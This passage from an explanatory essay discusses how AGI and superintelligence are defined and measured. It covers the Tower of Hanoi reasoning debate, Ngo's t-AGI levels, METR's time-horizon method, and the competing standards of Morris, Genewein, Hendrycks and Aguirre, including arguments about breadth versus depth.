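Alex Lawsen replied within days, in a short paper that listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. Solving the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so 15 disks take 32,767 moves. Even at five tokens a move, that is about 164,000 tokens, and Apple had allowed 64,000. Some river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When Lawsen asked models for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, they wrote one. He later said that the paper had begun partly as a joke and contained mistakes, but these objections were sound.

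They do not account for all of the failures. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, which would fit easily within the limit. One model solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river crossing that takes 11. Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. Once they removed the impossible river crossings, models solved some crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers but still had trouble with about eight disks, even when able to work in stages.

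Small errors may explain much of the remaining failure. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will complete 1,023 moves without a mistake only about 36% of the time. For 32,767 moves, the chance is practically zero. A person who knew the method perfectly would probably make a mistake too.

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed that a system could avoid this failure. They divided a 20-disk puzzle into 1,048,575 moves, had copies of a small model choose each one separately, and kept sampling answers until one was clearly ahead. The system finished without an error, although the model was not trained for long reasoning. So the failure was not a fixed limit on what language models could do, but the researchers had to supply the method for solving the puzzle and the way to divide it up.

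### Turning long reasoning into short answers

Distillation means training a model on the output of a slower or larger one. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written-out reasoning from its large model R1. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, against 47.0% for a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone. Distillation reduced the computation needed for reasoning, but the smaller model still had to write out its steps.

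In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta tried to train a model to answer questions without writing out its steps. They had the model answer by slower methods, kept the answers on which repeated attempts agreed, and trained the same model to give those answers directly. When asked to join the last letters of several words, the model was right 30% of the time answering directly before training, 44.5% with the slow method, and 98% answering directly after training. It could beat the slow method because the researchers had filtered out many of that method's errors. But the training failed on school mathematics problems, where the model still needed to write out its steps.

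Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber (2024) had more success by removing the steps gradually. They first trained a small model, GPT-2 Small, to multiply with all the working written out, then deleted the working little by little as training continued. The model could then multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing out any working, with up to 99% accuracy. Ordinary training on questions and answers did not get it past four digits. A larger model trained by the gradual method solved just over half of a set of school mathematics problems without writing any steps.

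Multiplication suits this kind of training because the method is always the same and a computer can produce as many correct examples as researchers want. Chess and Hex are similar. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition were a regular environment and plenty of practice with clear feedback. Networks seem to need much the same before they can turn long reasoning into quick judgement. So much practice is also worthwhile only if similar problems will come up many times, as in Jones's example.

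Some problems still can't be solved in a quick answer. A network does a fixed amount of calculation before each token, and a long enough calculation will exceed that amount if it cannot be shortened or split up. After special training, a small model can multiply nine-digit numbers in a quick answer, but it could not multiply numbers of arbitrary length that way. A quick answer is also not enough when a chess engine has to prove a win against every possible reply, because a network's estimate is not a proof, even when its confidence is high.

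Long reasoning cannot replace fast judgement when a system lacks information. More thought will not reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has run, and a model that has never learned to recognise a rare disease may reason about a photograph for hours without identifying it. Original research problems are difficult for a different reason. There may be no solved examples from which to learn a quick answer, so a person or system has to solve the problem slowly first.

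## Time limits as part of the definition, from 2023

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a definition of AGI that gives human experts a time limit. A "t-AGI" outperforms the majority of experts at most kinds of cognitive work when each expert has time t per task. This makes AGI a series of levels instead of a single threshold.

| Time the experts have | Some of Ngo's examples |
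|---|---|
| One second | Trivia, recognising objects in pictures, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| One minute | Questions about a short text or video, common-sense reasoning, looking up facts |
| One hour | Exams, short articles, diagnosing patients, learning the rules of a new game |
| One day | Negotiating a business deal, developing an app, reviewing a scientific paper |
| One month | Supervising a large project, writing an operating system, making a scientific discovery |
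| One year | Basically everything |

Ngo stops at a year because he thinks people can almost always split longer projects into parts that don't require anyone to keep the whole project in mind. He mentions the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as a project that took much longer, but Andrew Wiles worked on it mostly alone for about seven years, so it is not an obvious example of work that people could have split up.

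He chose experts as the comparison group because laypeople have little experience with most tasks. Most people cannot program at all, so it isn't clear what beating "most humans" at programming would mean. He doubted that the exact level of expertise would make much difference.

Ngo expected long tasks to be hard for machines for several reasons. Even people struggle to act coherently over long periods. The longer a language model works on something, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computation and real-world time, so developers can collect fewer examples.

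His definition limits the experts' time but not the machine's. He set aside how many copies of a system run and for how long, because he expected any system that could do a task to need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. The imaginary System D, for example, performs poorly in its first minute but better than any expert after a month. If it may spend a month on questions that experts get one minute to answer, it could count as a one-minute AGI, although it would be useless to anyone who needed the answer in a minute.

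The definition also doesn't specify which tools the experts may use. A reader of Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* objected to all comparisons with humans for this reason, arguing that an expert does far more mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and even more with mathematical software.

Ngo defined superintelligence by the number of people as well as the time they have. A "(t, n)-AGI" beats any group of n people working together for time t, and by superintelligence he usually means a system that beats eight billion people working for a year. That is 40,000 times as many person-years as the 200,000 that Genewein and colleagues allow their experts. The gap in difficulty is smaller than that, because most of the eight billion know nothing about any particular problem and would find it very hard to coordinate. Genewein's experts also have ten years, which would help with work that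 has to be done in sequence.

Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from one-hour AGIs. He predicted that by the end of 2025 neural networks would beat any human at any computer task a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. In early 2026, however, Todd found that the best models could complete several-hour coding tasks but still often failed at simple web navigation. A single value of t cannot describe such a system, because its ability does not depend only on how long a task takes.

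### Experts and machines with the same budget

In 2024, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, made one of the closest comparisons to Ngo's. Its test, RE-Bench, consisted of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at the problems. AI agents, meaning language models that could run programs and use tools, worked on the same problems.

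With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but the experts gained more from extra time.

Under Ngo's definition, the agents of 2024 would have passed on these seven problems at two hours and failed at 32. However, the researchers got the experts' 32-hour figure by taking the best result from separate eight-hour attempts, not by having one person work for 32 hours. Someone who could build on the first day's work for three more days might have done better.

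METR later made a similar comparison with money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent produce the same improvement. The agent gives better value on smaller budgets, and the person on larger ones. METR applied this measure to a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed.

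Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per attempt, and METR estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The agents started from a program that volunteers had already made more than 20 times faster, so the easy improvements had already been made. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the program's speed by about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were random noise. The cost of the human work is also very uncertain, partly because it comes from interviews with only two contributors and an AI model's estimates. Even so, a limit on money has an advantage over a limit on time because it includes the cost of running many copies at once.

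### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of the tasks a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours average two hours.
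2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In its simplest form, the curve is

> odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)^b

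where b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance, and odds of 4 mean an 80% chance.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, released three months earlier, as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon was more than double GPT-5's at 50% but only two minutes longer at 80%.

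These figures give a b of about 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.58 for Opus 4.5, and we can use those values to calculate the rest of each curve.

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted success | Opus 4.5's predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |

Opus 4.5 did much better than GPT-5 on long tasks, but its curve was flatter. The same calculation puts 99% success at tasks of about 29 seconds for GPT-5 and 7 seconds for Opus 4.5. These estimates are too uncertain to conclude that GPT-5 was more reliable, because small errors in the curve have a large effect so far from its middle. This is partly why METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would also require many more very short tasks.

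*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's response to METR's May 2026 results, calls a 50% success rate a low bar that gives no information about reliable performance. This matters less when the work is easy to check. If tests can show whether a program works, a system that succeeds half the time can try again after a failure. But trying again helps only if the system doesn't fail the same task every time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

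### Why METR could not measure beyond 16 hours

METR can locate the 50% point only if a system fails enough of its tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that after Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model might therefore have been barely better than its predecessors or much better.

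In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The model's horizon was at least 16 hours, but METR could not tell how much longer. Marcus pointed out that there was still plenty of room to measure progress at 80% success. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as four hours.

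Other researchers had the same problem when measuring quick answers. Many tasks in *Think Fast*, a set of tests for models that may not write out any reasoning, were too easy for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests used in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. The paper estimated its time horizon at 7.2 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to no upper limit. This result is compatible with either a large or a fairly ordinary advance in fast judgement.

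Even for shorter time horizons, estimates depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) replaced its original tasks with a larger set in January, its estimates rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5, and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, though the models themselves had not changed.

Horizons also depend on estimates of how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions. METR averages only successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter, and including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were consistently slower or faster than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A five-hour horizon could then be about two hours or eleven and a half hours. But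 the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models equally does not change how fast they improve.

Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Ngo's levels may be similarly uneven, so moving from one minute to one hour may be a smaller advance than it appears.

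In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the update. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR told models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

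### Why a software horizon is not a t-AGI rating

A 16-hour horizon does not show that a system is a 16-hour AGI, because Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks and METR's horizons come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR says that a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do every intellectual task a person can do in two hours. It found similar rates of improvement in other fields but different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Marcus doubted, for example, that Mythos Preview could watch a new two-hour film and sensibly discuss the main points of the plot.

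The two measures also use different standards for success. A t-AGI has to beat most experts who are given time t, whereas a system reaches a time horizon of t by completing half the tasks of that length. Suppose a system finishes a certain two-hour task half the time. If 90% of experts finish it within two hours, the system is less dependable than they are. If only 20% do, the system is more dependable, although its time horizon is the same in both cases.

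The contractors whom METR times are also new to each task. They are experienced professionals, but they don't know the code or the people who wrote it. An engineer who knows the project well could do the same work faster, by up to a factor of ten according to Naam, so a ten-hour task on METR's scale might take that engineer one hour.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace office workers, and quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work. Every task can be scored automatically, which leaves little room for judgement. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with anyone, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. His criticism of the tasks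 is a good reason not to apply the horizons to other kinds of work, but the improvement on software tasks is still real.

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which is less tidy. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models for users.

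Naam puts the time horizon at 80% success at about nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible requests. He calculates that extending METR's trend to the newest models gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long. If unfamiliarity with the work accounts for a factor of ten, messier tasks and other causes account for the remaining factor of three or four. The comparison isn't exact, since OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. Staff who trust a system more will probably give it harder work, which would hide some of its progress.

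Independent testing also found a gap between benchmark scores and performance on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its general index of AI capabilities.

A proper t-AGI rating would require a broad sample of cognitive tasks, with experts in each field working under the same time limit and judges comparing the results. Nobody has done this even for one hour. A one-month test would be extremely expensive, because hundreds of experts would each have to spend a month on work that may never be used.

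### The case for counting speed

Ngo's time limit applies to the people. A separate dispute concerns whether a machine's own speed should count towards its intelligence.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), scores AI systems on ten equally weighted domains, including speed, knowledge and memory. The speed domain measures how quickly a system can do simple things, such as reading a passage, comparing two items or reacting to a signal. A score of 100% represents the level of a well-educated adult. Todd reports that GPT-5 scored 57% overall and was far below the human level on speed.

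Under this weighting, a system that scored zero for speed and full marks for everything else would still get 90%. Going faster than people earns nothing extra, so the score cannot identify Bostrom's speed superintelligence. It also doesn't specify how long a system may spend on a hard problem. System D might react slowly and lose up to ten points, yet still be the best scientist in the world when given a month to work.

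*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also lists ten abilities, but speed is not among them. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly cognitive, because a system solves a problem sooner if it picks a good strategy or quickly connects the problem with something it knows. But speed also depends on the hardware and the network connection, so they recommend measuring response speed separately, for every ability.

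Measuring speed separately from the quality of answers seems better than combining them in a single score, because readers can see both. If a company moves a model to chips that are twice as fast, the model will give the same answers in half the time. A score that includes speed would count this as an increase in intelligence, and would count the delay from a bad internet connection as a decrease.

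Burnell and colleagues show why speed matters in practice with the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify hazards quickly as well as correctly. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 28 metres every second. If its software takes two seconds longer than a human driver to recognise a child in the road, the car will travel another 56 metres before it starts to brake, however accurate the software is.

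Conversation also has a short time limit. Tanya Stivers and colleagues (2009) studied ten languages and found that the gap between speakers' turns averaged about a fifth of a second. Planning even a single word usually takes longer than that, so people must start preparing a reply while the other person is still talking. A system that took a minute to give a perfect reply would be no good at negotiating face to face or calming an angry customer. Bostrom's 1997 definition of superintelligence includes social skills, so a definition like his requires at least some speed.

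### A machine that only looks up answers

The philosopher Ned Block (1981) argued that even perfect conversation would not prove intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he imagined a machine built to pass an hour-long Turing test. An interrogator can type only a finite number of messages in an hour, so in principle programmers could write down every sensible conversation of that length. After each message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line.

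The machine would answer sensibly whatever the interrogator typed, and with a fast enough memory it could do so at once. Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers and not only on the answers themselves. Burnell and colleagues instead judge only what a system can accomplish, which lets them compare people with machines that work very differently.

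Nobody could build Block's machine. If an interrogator chose among only 1,000 possible messages on each of 30 turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 10^90 conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block replied that this doesn't matter, since a definition of intelligence should apply correctly to any logically possible machine.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that a machine's limited storage matters a great deal if the test is meant to provide evidence of intelligence. If a real machine keeps responding sensibly to questions that nobody could have foreseen, it must have some general way of producing answers, because a table of them would not fit in its storage. Good answers are therefore strong evidence of intelligence in practice, even though Block's argument shows that they are not the same thing as intelligence by definition.

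The evidence is much weaker when the questions are known in advance. A system could pass a published exam of 500 questions with a table of 500 answers, and a model may have seen them all in training. A quick correct answer might then come from either memory or expert judgement like a chess master's. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend private test questions that systems have not seen. Changing the questions slightly also helps, because a stored answer will then usually be wrong.

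### The case for judging the best answer eventually reached

For some problems, it matters little how long a solution takes. A proof of a famous conjecture is worth as much after a year of work as after a second, and so is a vaccine design if it isn't needed urgently. Legg and Hutter left computing time out of their definition for related reasons. Faster chips can also shorten a month's work to a day, but they do not help a system that cannot solve the problem at all. On this view, System D is more intelligent than System C, which answers instantly but never improves.

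If a system only has to find the answer "eventually", a very simple program would be as good at proving theorems as any mathematician. The program, which Newell, Shaw and Simon called the British Museum algorithm, lists every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checks whether each one is a valid proof of a given theorem. If a proof exists, the program will find it. But with an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10^2,000 strings of length 1,000, so the program would never reach an interesting proof in practice.

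Block's machine uses an impossible amount of memory instead of thinking, and the proof-lister uses an impossible amount of time. Real systems have limited memory and time, which is why intelligence is useful. Judging only the best answer still requires a deadline, though it can be generous. A one-year deadline would let System D show what it can do but would rule out the proof-lister. For a self-driving car, the deadline has to be a fraction of a second.

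## Whether average competence at every task is already superintelligence

Deadlines do little to settle whether System B, an imaginary system that matches the average practitioner in every occupation, is superintelligent. A good nurse usually can't draft a tax appeal or work out whether a bridge will stand. No person is competent at everything, so a system that is would exceed every individual and, on this argument, would already be superintelligent.

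In Asia Times in early 2026, the economist Noah Smith applied a stronger version of the breadth argument to existing systems. He wrote that an AI can be an expert in all complex subjects at once, while a person can be an expert in only one or two. "Expert" overstates their ability, since none of the models Hong tested on Epoch AI's own work met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But the breadth argument depends only on competence across subjects.

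A simple model shows how it works. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations and each person has trained in two. In every occupation, the median practitioner scores 50 and an untrained adult scores 5. A typical person's average over all the occupations is then

> (2 × 50 + 998 × 5) ÷ 1,000 = 5.09

System B scores 50 in every occupation, so it averages 50, almost ten times the person's average. More talent would hardly raise the person's average, since even someone who scored 100 in both of their occupations would average only 5.19. To average 50, a person would have to score 100 in 474 occupations, which would take over 1,400 years at three years of training for each.

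The result is very different if "average" refers to all adults instead of practitioners. If people are spread evenly across the occupations, only two adults in 1,000 have trained for any given one, so the median adult is untrained and scores 5. A system at that level in every occupation averages 5, slightly less than a typical person, who has trained for one. "Average human level at every task" can therefore describe a system that outscores everyone alive on this measure, or one that scores below anybody who has learned a job. Other standards fall in between, such as the median adult after a month of training. If a month raised the score to 15, a system at that level would average nearly three times as much as a typical person.

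System B could also finish some projects that no individual could. Turning an old mill into a clinic might take structural engineering, nursing and planning law, each at a score of 50. Everyone in the model scores 5 in at least one of these, but System B is competent in all three. It is also competent in every other set of three occupations, of which there are roughly 166 million.

However, System B fails every problem that needs a score of 95. A surgeon who scores 95 at surgery and 50 in her other occupation averages about 5.1, yet she can save a patient whom System B cannot. The average also gives equal weight to occupations that nobody would ask one person to combine. A hospital that needs a nurse will compare System B with nurses and find it ordinary. And 500 people with different pairs of occupations could cover all 1,000 between them, so System B has a higher average than any individual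 but only equals a well-organised group of that size.

### Abilities that everyone has

The breadth argument relies on skills that take years to learn. It is much weaker for basic mental abilities, which most people have to some degree.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems on ten such abilities, including memory, attention and reasoning, with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They expect a system above the sample's median on all ten to do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample at anything. They would still want more evidence before drawing conclusions, because any sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

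Some people are above the median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, the share would be one in 11. Either way, a large city would contain many such people, so a system slightly above average on all ten abilities would not exceed every individual.

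*A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as its standard, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises as versatility and proficiency. Such a person combines basic abilities with learned skills, and can read, reason and remember in almost any field but is proficient in only a few occupations. A system could match that person and still be far from System B.

### The Levels of AGI table

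*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out the table of AGI levels that many later writers use. Its six rows rank systems by depth, and its two columns sort them by breadth, as narrow or general.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Online workers doing tasks for a computer system |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
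| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None; this would be ASI |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at writing English, for example, a system has to match the median among people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so it may do much better on some. In September 2023, a year before the first widely used reasoning models, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics.

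System B is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults in everything, which makes it a Competent AGI, three levels below ASI. The version that matches only untrained adults is an Emerging AGI. These rankings are low because the table ranks systems by how they compare with skilled people on each task. Competence across many tasks puts a system in the general column, but only greater skill at those tasks can raise its level. A system gets no extra credit for having all the skills at once, although the breadth argument is based entirely on that combination.

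A typical person in the occupations model would not be a Competent AGI either, since that person is competent at two occupations and unskilled at 998. Morris and colleagues still call people generally intelligent, while accepting that individuals perform unevenly. Their Competent level therefore requires more breadth than any person has, although "Competent" sounds modest. They consider this level the best match for most earlier definitions of AGI and think reaching it might bring rapid social change. OpenAI's standard, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, fits their Exceptional level better.

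Morris and colleagues expect that a general system will have to do a very high share of tasks, but probably not 100%. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) replaces the two columns with five degrees of generality. The fourth covers most human cognitive domains, and the fifth every human cognitive task. A system competent in 950 of the 1,000 occupations would reach the fourth degree. System B would reach the fifth if the occupations include every cognitive task. Morris and colleagues would probably put both systems in the same cell.

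They describe how a test could work but do not propose one. To show that a system has not reached a level, testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Testers would keep adding new tasks, and a system that passed most of them would qualify once its remaining failures were too unusual to matter in practice. An ASI might also have abilities that no human has, such as communicating with animals, and any success at those would put it ahead of 100% of humans.

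### DeepMind's higher standard

Genewein and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Levels of AGI, put AGI at about the same place and ASI much higher.

Genewein and colleagues describe an AGI as roughly as intelligent as one human and equate their median-human standard with Competent AGI, but Morris and colleagues measure Competent AGI against skilled adults. In the occupations model, the median adult scores 5 and the median skilled adult 50, a tenfold difference. Genewein and colleagues take as their guide the kind of measure that averages over many tasks, and on such a measure a system at 50 would not be roughly as intelligent as one human. The difference matters less for their purpose, which is to study how AI might progress from AGI to something far beyond it. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already.

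Their ASI must beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts at virtually any task, even if it has perhaps one year and they have ten. The experts can come from the whole human population, and the ASI must beat the best result they could achieve, whether as a large group, a small group or a single person. If one brilliant mathematician would solve a problem sooner alone than with 20,000 colleagues, the ASI has to beat that mathematician working alone.

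This excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold because they are narrow, and System B because it is shallow. Enough copies of System B might match the experts at cataloguing a national archive, which takes a lot of ordinary work, but they would fail at almost any research problem that required expertise.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which may operate together: scaling up existing methods, inventing new ones, having large numbers of AIs work together, and using AI to improve AI. They also say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, falling between their definitions of AGI and ASI. This applies the breadth argument to expert rather than average competence, since no single expert would equal the system in every field.

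If breadth is enough to make an expert-level system superintelligent, it is not obvious why System B should be excluded. Both have far more breadth than any person, so the difference must be depth. Unlike System B, an expert-level system could do the hardest work that most organisations ever need.

In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre gives nearly the same system a different name. His "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top expert level, and can learn new skills. He says that no human has this type of intelligence, and compares it to a large collection of top experts combined. He reserves "superintelligence" for systems that go beyond that.

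| What the system can do, in nearly every field | Morris and colleagues | Genewein and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an untrained adult | Emerging AGI | Unclear | Unclear |
| Match the median practitioner | Competent AGI | AGI | Human-competitive |
| Match a good expert | Expert AGI | Arguably a form of superintelligence | Expert-competitive |
| Beat any one person | ASI | Above AGI, below ASI | Full AGI |
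| Beat large groups of experts | ASI | ASI | Superintelligence |

The word "average" or "median" makes the entries for an untrained adult unclear. Aguirre, for example, describes his "human-competitive" systems once as working at the level of a typical professional and once at average human level.

### Standards that most people would fail

One objection to Aguirre's definition of AGI is that a definition of general intelligence is useless if it excludes most humans, because people are our standard examples of it. No single person has ever met the requirement to do "anything a human can do," which is stricter than it sounds because it includes Einstein's physics and Beethoven's music. Such a definition also makes AGI seem distant when machines may already match ordinary people at a great many things.

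Johnson reports that four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reached a similar conclusion in a February 2026 comment in *Nature*. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their claim that, by reasonable standards and with fair comparisons, generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply on Gary Marcus's newsletter, objects that much of the case rests on benchmarks. A benchmark tests particular abilities under controlled conditions, so a high score does not prove general intelligence.

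*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) starts from the same limits on individual people but concludes the opposite, that human intelligence isn't general. People define generality by what humans can do and then use humans as the model of it, which is circular. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people. On this view, a standard for generality that excludes most humans may be correct.

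There is also a practical reason to define superintelligence strictly, since much of what people hope or fear from advanced AI, such as new medicines and new weapons, depends on abilities that most people lack. A million untrained adults could not perform heart surgery, so we would learn little about what a system could do from knowing that it had matched one of them.

The objection seems right about the word "general", but it doesn't apply to definitions of superintelligence, which are meant to exclude every human. Much of the dispute is about names, since what Aguirre calls AGI is close to what Genewein and colleagues would arguably call a form of superintelligence.

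Part of it is about more than names, because the scores in the occupations model count only what people can do now, while some people think general intelligence is mainly the ability to work out how to do something new. A typical adult could learn almost any one of the 1,000 occupations in a few years, though not all of them. If somebody invents a new occupation, people will learn it, but System B might have only the skills it started with and never score above 5 in it. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring general systems to be able to learn new skills, as does Aguirre.

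### The last weakness

System B has exactly average skill at everything, which is unlikely in a real system. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, points out that the first machine at least as good as a person at every skill will in practice be much better at many of them. A figure on its website shows a system that has only just reached human level on its weakest skill and is already far above it on most others.

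Suppose people score 50 on each of four skills, a system scores 400, 100, 50 and 10, and its scores double every year. Its lowest score reaches 50 after about 2.3 years. By then the others have risen to 2,000, 500 and 250, which are 40, 10 and 5 times the human level. A system that had only just become "human-level" at everything would therefore hardly seem human-level overall.

Two things could narrow the gap. Developers may put most of their effort into the weakest skills, and some skills may have a ceiling not far above the best people. Smith suggests that AI may never get much better than thoughtful humans at recommending a film or choosing where to have lunch. Still, AI Impacts' argument makes the breadth argument stronger in practice, because a real system that never fell below the median practitioner would probably be far above it in many occupations.

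A single weakness could also delay the label for a long time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car. The paper favors tracking specific abilities, such as expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It still uses "superintelligence" for systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks, so System B would not qualify.

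AI Impacts illustrates a similar problem with hairdressers. If machines gave slightly worse haircuts so cheaply that they replaced every hairdresser, they would still not be human-level under a strict definition. If the same happened in every occupation, people could lose all their jobs to machines that were not "human-level" in any of them. Calling a machine human-level whenever buyers prefer it doesn't work either, because companies already pay more for some microscopes than for a worker, and those microscopes would then count as human-level.

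### Whether breadth leads to discoveries

Those who think superintelligence requires deep expertise can argue that discoveries come from people at the very top of a field. If every discovery needed a score of 95, System B would never make one, however many subjects it covered.

However, some discoveries might need only moderate knowledge of two fields that nobody has combined. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a general AI may gain skills nobody trained it for by combining its knowledge with its ability to reason, although narrow systems can still be better in their own domains. One of Smith's readers gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician Gerhard Frey noticed that if the theorem were false, there would be an elliptic curve of a kind that many mathematicians believed impossible. Andrew Wiles's proof depends on this connection between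 two distant parts of mathematics. But Frey was a specialist, and the proof took Wiles years of deep work, so the example shows that breadth is valuable but not that moderate knowledge of both fields would have been enough.

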